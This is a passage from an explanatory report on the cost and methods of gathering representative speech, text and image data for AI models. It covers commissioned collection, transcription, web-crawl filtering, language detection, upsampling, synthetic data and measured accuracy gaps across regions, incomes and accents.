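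Recording many speakers for a short time each raises recruitment costs. The Vaani project limited each speaker to 15 minutes and aimed for at least 800 speakers per district, balanced by gender and spread evenly over ages 20 to 70. Local coordinators travelled to find them, and the vendors checked identity documents and phone locations. The average speaker supplied about 12 minutes, so each hour of recordings needed five people. If finding each person cost $5.40, as in Kenya, recruitment would cost $27 per hour of recordings, compared with $5.40 if everyone recorded for an hour.

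Karya, one of the companies collecting the data, says on its *Project Vaani* page that the final goal is more than 150,000 hours from about a million people in 773 districts. At the African project's rate of $244 an hour, that would cost about $37 million. This is only a rough estimate, since wages and travel costs in India may differ a lot.

The travel cost per recorded hour depends mainly on how many people come. Under AfriVoices-KE's allowances, a field worker's day away from home might cost 12,000 shillings (about $92) for a room, a venue, three meals and phone credit. That adds less than $5 to the cost of each recorded hour if 20 people each record for an hour, and about $18 if only five do.

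### Prompts and transcripts

Before speakers can be recorded reading aloud, someone has to find or write the sentences. CLEAR Global's *3.1 Designing your project* describes a speech collection project in Nigeria. The nonprofit found only about 1,500 usable sentences in Shuwa Arabic, so linguists wrote or adapted more, and up to three people recorded each one. The organisation planned to collect 50 to 100 hours of speech in each of three languages over 13 months.

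Written translations can cost more to collect than recorded speech. For *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a collection of translated speech in Nigerian languages, more than 250 people each received $15 for recording about 250 sentences, or 6 cents a sentence. Translators received 50 cents a sentence, and translation cost more than $11,000 in total.

When people speak freely, the developer needs no script but has to pay for transcription. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) reports how long this takes in Bambara, a major language of Mali. Ten transcribers corrected automatic transcripts of about 53 hours of speech over 25 working days. If they worked eight hours a day, each hour of speech took about 36 hours of work. In a supervised test with three of the transcribers, it took about 30 hours.

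A professional usually needs three to six hours to transcribe an hour of English. Bambara takes much longer, mainly because few people regularly write it. All the transcribers who answered a survey had degrees, but two-thirds had studied Bambara for less than three years, since Malian schools teach in French. They also had to decide how to spell different dialects. Low wages therefore do not necessarily make transcription cheap. At $5 an hour, the 36 hours of work for an hour of Bambara cost $180, the top of the usual American price range for an hour of English.

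The bilingual transcribers for *AfriSwitch* (2026), a test set of African speech that mixes languages, earned $10 to $50 an hour. At those higher rates, transcribing an hour of Bambara speech would cost $360 to $1,800. Diarra and colleagues collected 612 hours of speech, and transcribing all of it at the measured speed would take one full-time worker about 11 years.

The cost of transcription is a good reason to transcribe only part of a collection. Vaani transcribed about 7% of its audio and the WAXAL partners 10% to 17%. If recording costs $30 an hour and transcription another $300, transcribing everything costs $330 per recorded hour, while transcribing 7% costs $51. The untranscribed audio is still useful, because a model can learn much about the sounds of a language without transcripts.

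A developer could avoid transcription by asking everyone to read aloud, but Diarra and colleagues point out that this requires enough speakers who can read the language. Relying on reading would exclude most Bambara speakers.

### How cheap recruitment distorts a sample

Reading aloud is one cheap method that changes who takes part. *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers*, by Abraham, Goel and colleagues, describes another. Existing speech collection platforms typically reach city dwellers who are familiar with digital technology, and their dialects often differ greatly from those of people on low incomes.

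Advertising on social media makes the trade-off easy to measure. For *How to improve representativeness and cost-effectiveness in samples recruited through meta*, Neundorf and Öztürk advertised an unpaid online survey on the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They recruited people in Britain, Turkey, Spain and the Czech Republic in early 2021 and compared several ad settings.

The advertising that was cheapest per view was the most expensive per participant. In Britain, a "reach" campaign, which shows an advertisement to as many people as possible, reached about 656,000 people, but only six completed the survey, at £54.50 each. A "conversion" campaign shows the advertisement widely at first, tracks who finishes the survey, and then concentrates on users who seem likely to do the same. It reached only 56,000 people but produced 1,032 completed surveys at £0.33 each.

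The people most likely to finish were usually older men with degrees, so the program spent more of the budget on them. To prevent this, Neundorf and Öztürk split the budget equally among 18 advertisements, one for each combination of three age groups, two genders and three education categories. The table compares conversion campaigns with and without this cross-targeting.

| | Britain, no targeting | Britain, cross-targeting | British population | Turkey, no targeting | Turkey, cross-targeting | Turkish population |
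|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per completed survey | £0.25 | £0.47 | – | £0.19 | £0.25 | – |
| Completed surveys | 678 | 355 | – | 613 | 479 | – |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 5% | 11% | 29% | 13% | 30% | 37% |
| Women | 39% | 49% | 51% | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| Without a degree | 34% | 48% | 70% | 20% | 45% | 80% |
| Less interested in politics | 23% | 27% | 43% | 31% | 37% | 48% |

The imbalance is worse for combinations of traits. Men over 54 with degrees made up about 30% of the untargeted samples in Britain, Turkey and Spain, but 2% to 5% of those countries' populations. Women under 55 without degrees made up at most 5% of the samples, but 20% to 30% of the populations.

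Cross-targeting nearly doubled the price per participant in Britain, but untargeted sampling was not clearly better value. Under Harding and colleagues' penalty for mismatch, applied to the three age groups, the 678 untargeted participants are equivalent to about 234 perfectly matched ones. The 355 cross-targeted participants, who cost almost the same in total, are equivalent to about 253. In Turkey, the equivalents are 393 for the untargeted sample and 462 for the cross-targeted one. For education alone, the untargeted British sample is still equivalent to more people, at 430 against 297, because it is much larger. But if a combination of traits describes 25% of the population and only 2% of the sample, that group's part of the penalty alone makes 678 participants equivalent to fewer than 220.

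A simpler method used eight separate advertisements, one for each age group, gender or education category. Each completed survey cost about the same as with no targeting in Turkey and less in Spain (£0.75 instead of £0.85). The samples were somewhat more balanced than with no targeting, but less balanced than with cross-targeting.

Targeting improved the sample much less on traits it did not use. In Spain, 60% of people had little interest in politics, but they made up only 17% of the untargeted sample and 21% of the cross-targeted one. A developer who recruits chatbot testers this way could likewise balance their ages and still get too many people who enjoy answering questions on a screen, which weighting by age cannot correct.

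Meta has changed its advertising system since 2021, so the prices are out of date, but the basic problem is likely to remain as long as the program selects the people who are cheapest to recruit. A recording session would also cost much more than these surveys, which were unpaid and took about seven minutes.

### Who pays

Companies fund many of these collections. Sony AI paid for FHIBE, and Google funds Vaani and helped create WAXAL. Meta supported African Next Voices and a Mozilla Foundation fund that helped more than 170 language communities join Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record and check speech. It also supported new datasets in 11 African languages.

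Governments and foundations often pay together. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Common Voice receives $3.4 million investment* describes a grant for Kiswahili speech, funded by the Gates Foundation, Germany's development agency and the British foreign ministry. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, a group of donors pledged $10 million for African languages, according to Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*. A Gates Foundation official told Devex that the work would need $50 million over four years.

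Public and charitable money matters because many of these datasets are open. A company that pays for an open Kiswahili dataset also helps its competitors, so each company has some reason to wait for somebody else to pay. A company that keeps its data private avoids this problem, but its competitors may then pay to record much the same data.

A new coalition is meant to coordinate this spending. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), a September press release, lists 60 initial members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank Group, the British foreign ministry, Senegal's telecommunications ministry, and data collectors such as Karya and Digital Umuganda. The coalition wants an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in AI models to be able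 to use AI in their own language and voice within five years.

The members of the Gates Foundation's language data coalition plan to build open language data, measure progress, turn the data into working tools and protect the people who use them. Each member will contribute expertise and resources, but they will work out the coalition's structure over the coming year, so it is too early to say how much new data it will pay for. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the foundation had committed $1 billion to AI a week earlier, but that money is for health, education and farming in general, and language data may receive only a small part of it.

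### Collection budgets and the cost of computing

These sums are small compared with what leading developers spend on computing to train their models. Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run, but $100 million for computing is probably a low estimate for the largest models of 2026. FHIBE's budget, excluding staff, would be 0.8% of that, and the Gates grant for African Next Voices would be 2.2%. The $50 million said to be necessary for African languages over four years would be half. At $244 an hour, $100 million would buy about 410,000 hours of speech, 13 times what Vaani has released.

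Collection looks cheap in this comparison because the datasets are small. OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that links pictures to text, on 400 million images copied from the web. Buying that many would cost about $430 million at GeoDE's price per image, or about $12 billion at the $29.90 that Sony paid vendors for each image it released. A large developer can easily afford to commission a test set or several thousand hours of speech in a neglected language, but replacing all its crawled data with commissioned data could cost many times as much as the computing.

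## How far crawled, open and synthetic data can be made to fit the users

Developers often try to get a better match from existing data instead of commissioning new data. They can crawl more of the web, discard less of what they crawl, repeat text in scarce languages, translate captions, or use one model to generate examples for another.

### Where groups drop out of a web crawl

A page ends up in a training set only if someone puts it online, a crawler visits it, software labels its language correctly and the filters keep it. Each stage loses a share of the pages that survived the one before, so the losses compound.

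| Stage | Fraction that gets through | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| On the public web | 40% | 40,000 |
| Within the crawler's reach | 25% | 10,000 |
| Correct language label | 60% | 6,000 |
| Past the quality filter | 30% | 1,800 |

Only 1,800 of the 100,000 pages written, or 1.8%, reach the model. A perfect crawler, perfect labels and a filter that kept everything would raise that to 40,000 pages, 22 times as many, without the developer paying any writers. But no change to the crawl would recover the other 60,000 pages, which might be letters, exercise books and private messages.

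*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that Common Crawl follows links from a list of starting addresses that it first crowdsourced in 2008. It may therefore never find a site that no known page links to. Data Science for Social Impact, the Pretoria lab behind the AfirkaLLM project, asked speakers of African languages for better starting points, and 85 people in 19 countries listed 700 web addresses in 34 languages.

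The lab reports that the campaign added 343,000 African-language pages to Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl, or about 490 for each address on the list. The number of Setswana pages nearly quadrupled from one crawl to the next, and the number of Luganda pages more than doubled. Crawls vary anyway, so the campaign may not account for all of the increase. Still, the addition is large, since the 0.057% of a crawl in African languages comes to about 1.1 million pages if the crawl contains two billion.

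### Mislabelled languages

Once a page is in the archive, a program called a language detector guesses the language and labels the page with it. Developers use these labels to select text, so anyone building a Hausa dataset will miss a Hausa page labeled as Arabic.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language detectors go wrong on real web text. More than 80 volunteers labeled text in languages they knew, mostly their own, to produce a test of 373,230 lines in 109 languages. Detectors are graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when a detector misses text in a language and when it wrongly includes other text. GlotLID, one of the best open detectors, averaged 96.5 across the languages it supports on clean, professionally translated sentences, and 68.6 on the web text.

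One likely reason is that detectors for most small languages are trained mainly on religious texts. A detector trained on the Bible may not recognise the same language in an argument about football. The true scores on web text may be even lower, because the volunteers saw only pages that existing detectors or datasets had assigned to their languages.

OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose chatbot from 2025, identified African languages less well than GlotLID, a dedicated language detector that needs far less computing. On a pooled set of tests, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6. The gap was less than two points in 76 languages that most detectors support. Newer chatbots may do better, but running one on billions of pages would be expensive.

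False labels are an even bigger problem than missed pages when a language is rare. Suppose 10,000 of the billion pages in a crawl are in a small language. GlotLID's average false positive rate for African languages was 0.02%, and at that rate it would wrongly assign about 200,000 other pages to this language. Even if it also found all 10,000 real pages, fewer than 5% of the labels would be correct.

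Data Science for Social Impact therefore kept a page only when two detectors, GlotLID and AfroLID, agreed on its language. Its pipeline kept 109,062 of 892,000 shortlisted pages, or 12%. The labels on these pages are probably much more reliable, but the rule must have thrown out many genuine pages, because AfroLID scored only 43.5 on the web text in *CommonLID*.

Open data gave the lab far more text than its own filtered crawl did. The lab combined existing collections, including Wikipedia, and removed about nine million documents that were too short and a million duplicates. This left 16.5 million documents in 256 languages, with 18.6 billion tokens (word fragments). Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of the total, while 86 languages have fewer than 10,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

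### Quality filters

Developers filter crawled text because much of it is spam, menus and machine-made filler. A common filter is a small model trained to tell trusted sources from ordinary web pages. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which tests 16 filters on African American Language, describes one trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and similar sources from the rest of Common Crawl. The filter scores each new page by how closely it resembles the trusted sources, and the developer discards pages with low scores.

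Such a filter can reject good writing for being unlike an encyclopedia. Research cited in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* found that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *AboutMe* (2024) applied ten quality and English-detection filters to websites whose owners describe themselves. The filters removed sites at different rates depending on the owner's occupation. They also removed English pages from countries where English is not the main language, partly because they treat each page as being in a single language. A Manila shop's page that describes its goods in English and gives its opening hours in Tagalog could be removed for this reason.

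These text studies show whose pages disappear from the data, which is weaker evidence than a measured loss of accuracy. Research on image models provides both kinds of evidence.

Many developers filter image datasets with OpenAI's CLIP model. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and its caption into another, and the developer keeps the pair if the two lists are similar enough. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million web images and kept the top 30%, as the creators of a well-known dataset had done. Pairs with English captions passed 48% of the time, which implies a pass rate of about 20% for all other languages. The filter therefore raised the English share from 35.5% to about 57%, as expected from a model that learned from English captions.

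The filter also widened the gap between the numbers of men and women. Among photographs with a single face, software classified 42% more as men than as women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because a group that was already scarce loses more than its share. This did not happen to every group, as faces the software classified as Black passed the filter more often than those it classified as white. Some differences may also come from captions, which some websites write more carefully than others.

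### What filters do to image models

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of keeping only images with English captions. It compared models trained on English image-caption pairs alone, on pairs in all languages, and on pairs in all languages with the captions machine-translated into English. Each model processed ten billion pairs during training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

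| Test | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household items from 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Objects from six world regions | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet, mostly Western pictures | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Matching COCO pictures to captions | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

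With the English filter, the model scores more than five percentage points lower on landmarks than it does with translation. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO, the two most popular tests, would miss this and conclude that the filter improves the model. One model trained on English captions mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto.

The average gain on household items is small, but it is larger for poorer homes. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of items in the lowest-income homes and 62.4% in the highest-income homes, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Training on translated captions from all languages reduced the gap to 27.4 points. Pouget and colleagues also avoided most of the trade-off by training a model first on data from everywhere and then briefly on English data. This model could match the English-only model on the popular tests and still do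 better on the diverse ones.

Crawling far more data helps too. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared one pass through 100 billion image-text pairs with ten passes through 10 billion, using the same amount of computing. The larger dataset made no significant difference on standard tests, but it raised accuracy at guessing where a photograph of a household item came from, from 35.9% to 41.7%, presumably because the extra pairs included more pictures from places that are rare online.

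The researchers then used a quality filter to cut the data to five billion pairs, with CLIP as the filter in one version and their own model in another. Models trained on either filtered dataset did worse on tests of cultural diversity than models trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size. But larger datasets did not correct every imbalance. Models that had to label random images "male" or "female" labelled about 85% of them "male", whether the dataset contained one billion pairs or 100 billion.

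### Giving scarce languages more weight

After filtering, a developer still has to decide how often the model sees each language. Drawing text in proportion to its amount would leave scarce languages with almost nothing, so developers often use upsampling, which means drawing on the scarce text more often than its size would suggest. The usual formula, given in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), raises the size of each language to a power between 0 and 1:

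share of training = *s*^*a* / (sum of *s*^*a* over all languages)

Here *s* is the amount of text in a language and *a* is the power. Setting *a* to 1 keeps the original proportions, and setting it to 0 gives every language the same share. Papers often write *a* as 1/τ and call τ the temperature.

Suppose one language has 99 units of text, another has 1, and the model trains on 100 units in total. Raising each size to the power *a* = 0.3 gives 99^0.3 ≈ 3.97 and 1^0.3 = 1, so the small language gets 1/4.97, or about 20%, of the training data. The model therefore trains on that language's one unit of text about 20 times.

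| Power *a* | Small language's share of training | Passes through its text | Fraction of the large language's text that the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 4 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 9 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 81% |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 51% |

The allocation rule for newly collected examples also raised a group's size to a power below 1, but it used the group's share of the population as the size. Upsampling uses the amount of text available, so two languages with a million speakers each can get very different shares of the training data if one community writes more online.

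Some developers use the method to change the language mix only slightly. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a dataset for Southeast Asia in which English made up 94.3% of the words. The developers set τ to 1.21, making *a* about 0.83, which lowered English only to 89.7%. They chose this value to match the share of English in the training data of Llama 2, an older Meta model, rather than the needs of people in the region.

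### How much repetition helps

Repeating text helps only up to a point, because a model eventually starts to memorise it instead of learning more about the language. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that the benefit falls quickly after about four passes. Based on the same research, the training data for Princeton's *Lugha-Llama*, a set of models for African languages, repeats the rarest languages at most four times.

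Both projects used UniMax, a method that aims to give every language the same amount of training but limits the number of passes through any text. The training that small languages cannot use within that limit goes to the larger ones. In the example with 99 units and 1 unit, a limit of four passes would give the small language 4% of the training, instead of the 20% it gets when *a* = 0.3. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* set the limit at six. Its models went through the Swedish text once, the Estonian text about four and a half times, and the text of the smallest languages six times.

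In experiments, upsampling consistently helps scarce languages, but the harm to other languages varies. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) tested it on a small language model using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Lowering *a* from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced perplexity by 9% in the scarcest language and by 3% and 6% in two mid-sized ones, but raised it by 2% to 13% in the four largest. The developers cared most about the large languages, so they stopped upsampling.

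The loss was smaller in Wang and colleagues' image models. Seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Maori, together supplied about 0.8% of the captions, and the researchers raised each to 1%. Results improved clearly in these languages and fell only slightly in the others. This may be because the other 93% of the training data kept its original mix, whereas a low value of *a* changes the whole mix.

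*Omnilingual ASR*, Meta's speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, prioritised languages with little data. It did best on them when every language had an equal share of the training data, however little speech was available, and by far the worst without upsampling. Speech may tolerate more repetition than text, but the model also had a different goal from Gamayun. Much of the disagreement about upsampling is therefore about whose accuracy matters, which an experiment cannot settle.

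Repetition helps most when a language already has a moderate amount of text. If a language has 50 million tokens, four passes provide 200 million training tokens, which could make a real difference. For the 86 African languages with fewer than 10,000 tokens, four passes provide fewer than 40,000. A thousand passes would raise the total, but the model would see the same few pages each time.

### Photographs of Southeast Asia

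*Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to build SEA-VL, a collection of captioned images that reflect life in 11 Southeast Asian countries. The team asked people for photographs, filtered existing web datasets and generated pictures with AI.

| Method | Time | Images | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing | 85 days | About 10,000 | At least 89% culturally relevant |
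| Filtering existing crawls | 4 days | About 1.27 million | About 85% culturally relevant |
| Generating images | – | None released | Below 1.5 out of 3 for correctness |

For crowdsourcing, contributors submitted photographs they had taken, with captions in English and their native language. At least two people then checked each image. Contributors could earn co-authorship of the paper, so crowdsourcing required mainly effort rather than wages.

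The filter needed examples of what to look for. Cahyawijaya and colleagues used two existing sets with about 1,700 Southeast Asian images between them. The method worked as follows:

1. A model converted every reference image and every web image into a list of numbers.
2. The program compared each web image with all the reference images and calculated its average similarity to them.
3. The researchers discarded everything with an average below 0.515, which removed about 99% of the images, and sorted the rest into five bands.
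4. People who knew the region judged 50 images from each band.
5. The researchers kept the two highest bands, which began at 0.545.

The filter kept about 0.1% of the images. In a dataset of about three million, it kept 3,590. The researchers then ran it on about 1.28 billion images from two large web datasets and got 1.72 million, or 1.27 million after removing near-duplicates.

If the relevance rates are accurate, crowdsourcing produced about 8,900 relevant images and filtering produced about 1.08 million, or 120 times as many in a twentieth of the time. The four days don't include the work of building the web datasets and reference sets, but later developers don't have to repeat it. Filtering could be so strict only because the starting pool was enormous. If the pool had contained a million images, only about a thousand would have passed the filter.

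Filtering compares less favourably in other ways. On a scale of 1 to 3, captions scored 2.94 for the crowdsourced images and 2.42 for the filtered ones. The duplicate remover was also unreliable. When people checked 50 pairs it ranked as most alike, just under half were real duplicates, so some of the 450,000 images it removed may have been distinct.

A filter also tends to select images similar to its reference images. Neither reference set covered Myanmar, Brunei or Timor-Leste. Pictures from these countries can pass if they resemble pictures from their neighbours, but a picture of a ceremony unlike anything in the reference sets would probably score low. Crowdsourcing had a similar weakness, because many more photographs came from Indonesia and Singapore than from Myanmar, Laos or Cambodia. But its organisers could see which countries were missing and look for contributors there.

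Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend filtered crawls for large training sets and crowdsourcing for demanding tests. This is sensible because having 15% irrelevant images does less harm in a training set than in a test. But they compared only the images, not models trained on them, so their results don't show how many filtered images are worth one crowdsourced image.

### Translated and generated data

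Machine translation works well when it lets a developer keep real material. In Pouget and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on translated captions beat one trained on captions in their original languages on all three geographically diverse tests in the table. Both models used the same photographs, so the translation made the photographs easier to learn from.

*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) found that adding translated pairs from other languages improved most vision tasks, even ones centred on English-speaking countries. This conflicts with the lower ImageNet scores in *No Filter*, but the studies used different datasets and filters. *Multilingual Diversity* also showed that a simple program could often tell from a picture alone whether its caption was originally in English, so an English-only filter also changes the mix of pictures.

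Machine-translating English text into a scarce language is a weaker substitute. It is far cheaper than paying human translators, and it can teach a model vocabulary and grammar. But the translated text still covers what English speakers chose to write about. A Wolof version of an article on American mortgages won't help a chatbot answer questions about savings groups in Dakar. Translation systems also make more mistakes in languages for which they had little training data.

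Generated images did badly in the Southeast Asian comparison. Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked four generators for pictures of named dishes, heritage sites and traditions, and people rated 50 pictures in each category from 1 to 3. The best model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, scored 1.42 for correctness on food and 1.38 on traditions, while real photographs scored close to 3. The team left generated images out of the collection because of this poor quality and because of restrictive licences.

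These were open models released between 2022 and early 2025, and image generators have improved since then, so the low scores are poor evidence about the best generators of late 2026. A developer could easily repeat the test, which needs only 150 pictures per model and a few judges who know the region. But better generators may not help every group equally. A generator that has learned to draw a famous noodle dish from thousands of photographs may still get a village festival wrong if its training data included only three photographs of it. The developer would then be training the new model on those mistakes.

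Generated captions for real photographs were much better. On heritage pictures, the best model's English captions scored 2.36 out of 3 for correctness, compared with 2.68 for human captions. On food pictures, the scores were 2.48 and 2.98. Captions in local languages were so poor that the team gave up on them.

Synthetic data has become part of mainstream research on AI for African languages. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI and insights on data scaling* describes a project, funded by the Gates Foundation until March 2026, with synthetic data as one of its three main areas of work. The nonprofit still concludes that technology for African languages lags behind that for English, French, Mandarin and the languages of India. A model has to be fairly good at a language before the sentences it generates are useful, so synthetic text is likely to help Swahili sooner than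 languages with a few thousand tokens. It works best for filling gaps in material a model already handles well, such as producing more phrasings of a common request.

### Better filtering or new collection

Some developers conclude from results like these that better filtering makes most targeted collection unnecessary. Their case is strong for anything that people photograph or write about in public. The standard pipeline discards much useful material, which a developer can recover with little effort by using better language detectors, keeping captions in other languages and relaxing quality filters. If the Southeast Asian project had spent 85 days on recruitment instead of four on filtering, it would have given up more than a million relevant pictures. Open collections also grow every year.

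The opposing argument is that filtering cannot supply data that was never online. Some volunteers for *CommonLID* knew a language well but had very little to label because the researchers could find so few pages in it. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues write that existing tools "break down for all but the highest resource languages", and that gathering more data is not enough to solve the problem. Even widely used languages have gaps. The web contains plenty of written Twi compared with most African languages, but probably few recordings of a blind man asking a chatbot for help beside a busy road.

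Both sides are right about different groups, and a developer can often find out cheaply which case applies. Speakers of a language could list 50 websites they use, and the developer could check how many are in the crawl, how many are labelled with the right language and how many pass the filters. If most of the sites are lost along the way, the developer should repair the pipeline first. If the speakers struggle to name ten sites, changing the filters won't help much, and the developer needs to record or commission new material.

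Filtering web data and collecting data directly also depend on each other. The Southeast Asian filter needed about 1,700 reference images and returned roughly 750 web images for each. Language detectors need text that speakers have labelled, and the African crawl grew because 85 people supplied web addresses. A developer with a small budget for targeted collection may therefore get the most from it by spending first on reference examples for a filter, such as a few hundred photographs from Timor-Leste, and then on training examples that the filter cannot find.

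## When targeted data improves a model, and when it does not

Training examples that no filter can find are worth buying only if they make the model better for the people who will use it. In some experiments, commissioned photographs and recordings led to large measured improvements, although a test can exaggerate the improvement if its examples closely resemble the training data. In others, extra data made no difference or lowered accuracy.

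### Replacing web photographs with commissioned ones

Ramaswamy and colleagues designed GeoDE, a set of 61,940 commissioned photographs, to record how ordinary objects look in different parts of the world. The photographs show 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, houses and spices, and come in roughly equal numbers from Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia and Europe. More than 4,500 people took them through Appen, a company that recruits online workers. They had instructions to take new photographs, each showing a single well-lit object that filled at least a quarter of the frame.

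The researchers tested OpenAI's CLIP model on these photographs. It recognised 85.8% of objects from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa. Regional differences were larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, where many stoves have only one or two burners.

The researchers then trained two models to test the GeoDE photographs as training data. One was trained on 38,353 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled web photographs. The other was trained on a set of the same size, in which 29,820 GeoDE photographs replaced most of the ImageNet ones. Both models used the same network, which had already learned from 1.4 million other images, and the researchers trained only its last layer.

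| Test photographs | Accuracy, ImageNet only | Accuracy, mostly GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% |
| GeoDE, East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% |
| GeoDE, Southeast Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% |
| GeoDE, Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| GeoDE, West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% |
| GeoDE, Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| GeoDE, average | 66.9% | 87.8% |
| Dollar Street | 60% | 69% |

The gap between Europe and Africa fell from 7.2 percentage points to 3.3. The gain was much smaller on Dollar Street, a separate collection of household photographs from 63 countries. The researchers tested the 13 kinds of object that appear in both collections. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% on light fixtures and from 19% to 36% on cleaning equipment, but it fell from 76% to 68% on dustbins and from 89% to 85% on stoves.

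### How much of the gain came from the collection method

GeoDE's own test exaggerates the benefit because its test and training photographs came from the same workers following the same instructions. People usually post pictures online because they find them interesting, while GeoDE's workers were paid to photograph requested objects, such as dustbins. A simple program could distinguish GeoDE images from ImageNet images 96% of the time. A model trained on GeoDE therefore learns this style of photograph, wherever the pictures come from. This probably explains much of the 20-point gain on European objects, since ImageNet already contained many Western pictures.

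To separate the effect of region from the effect of style, Ramaswamy and colleagues started with ImageNet alone and swapped in GeoDE photographs from one region at a time. They tested each model on that region and on Europe. Adding African photographs raised accuracy on both African and European pictures, but more on African ones, which suggests that the photographs did more than teach the model GeoDE's style. The other regions followed the same pattern. Accuracy was still improving when the photographs ran out, so more of them might have helped.

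The comparison with Europe is a sensible but imperfect check, because training on African photographs may also help a model recognize European objects. The Dollar Street gain may also come partly from style, since its pictures, like GeoDE's, show ordinary things in people's homes. A cleaner experiment would compare GeoDE's mixture with the same number of commissioned photographs from Europe alone, but GeoDE has only about 5,000 European training photographs, too few for that.

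### What one photograph is worth

Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how many images from one collection it takes to replace one from the other. They trained a model on 250 Dollar Street images and tested it on the rest of Dollar Street. A model trained on GeoDE needed 3,000 images to do as well on the same test. Those 3,000 images therefore had an effective sample size of 250, so each Dollar Street image was worth 12 GeoDE images. If GeoDE images cost $1.08 each, a developer whose users' photographs look like Dollar Street's should be willing to pay up to about $13 for an image that resembles them.

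On GeoDE's test, the model trained on 250 GeoDE images did better than a model trained on all 4,788 available Dollar Street images, so one GeoDE image was worth more than 19 from Dollar Street. The researchers conclude that GeoDE images have a higher relative value, but in these results an image's value also depends strongly on the test. The ratios would probably differ for larger training sets, where each extra image adds less.

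### Accuracy gaps in newer models

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. For newer vision models, *DINOv3* (2025) reports accuracy by income and region for a large Meta model, and *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tests cultural knowledge in models that handle both pictures and text. For language models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of questions about everyday culture.

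| Task | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising photographs, by income (*DINOv3*) | High income, 90.9% | Low income, 69.6% | 21 |
| Recognising photographs, by region (*DINOv3*) | Europe, 90.7% | Africa, 76.7% | 14 |
| Saying which country an item belongs to (*BLEnD-Vis*) | UK, 66.0% | Ethiopia, 43.8% | 22 |
| Questions about everyday culture (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | US, 79% | Ethiopia, 12% | 67 |

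The 67-point gap is probably out of date, because the safety report appeared in February 2026 and cites earlier work. Claude's recent scores in Yoruba suggest that language models have improved a lot since then. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, whose gaps may be smaller.

It is unclear whether better vision models close the accuracy gap between high-income and low-income homes. The gap was 27 points for SEERv2, an older model, 23 for DINOv2 and 21 for DINOv3. But *STAMP* (2026), which compares vision models of several designs on Dollar Street, found that better models gained more accuracy on high-income homes than on low-income ones.

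The evidence on speech is more discouraging. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of accented English. It measured word error rate, which is the number of mistakes divided by the number of words spoken, and compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error in each set. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers reading from a novel.

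The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the gap for the newest recogniser, Meta's Omnilingual ASR, had returned to the average for the whole period. On unscripted speech by Korean speakers of English, its error rate was 15 points higher than that of a model released four months earlier. Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600 languages, so broad language coverage does not guarantee good results across the accents of a single language.

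Metzger and colleagues suggest that developers miss such setbacks because they rarely test for them. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports considered a variety of accents. A shortage of data probably contributes too. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports that African American English makes up at most 0.18% of documents in open collections of training text, which matters for the language models that speech recognisers rely on.

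### Borrowing data from similar countries

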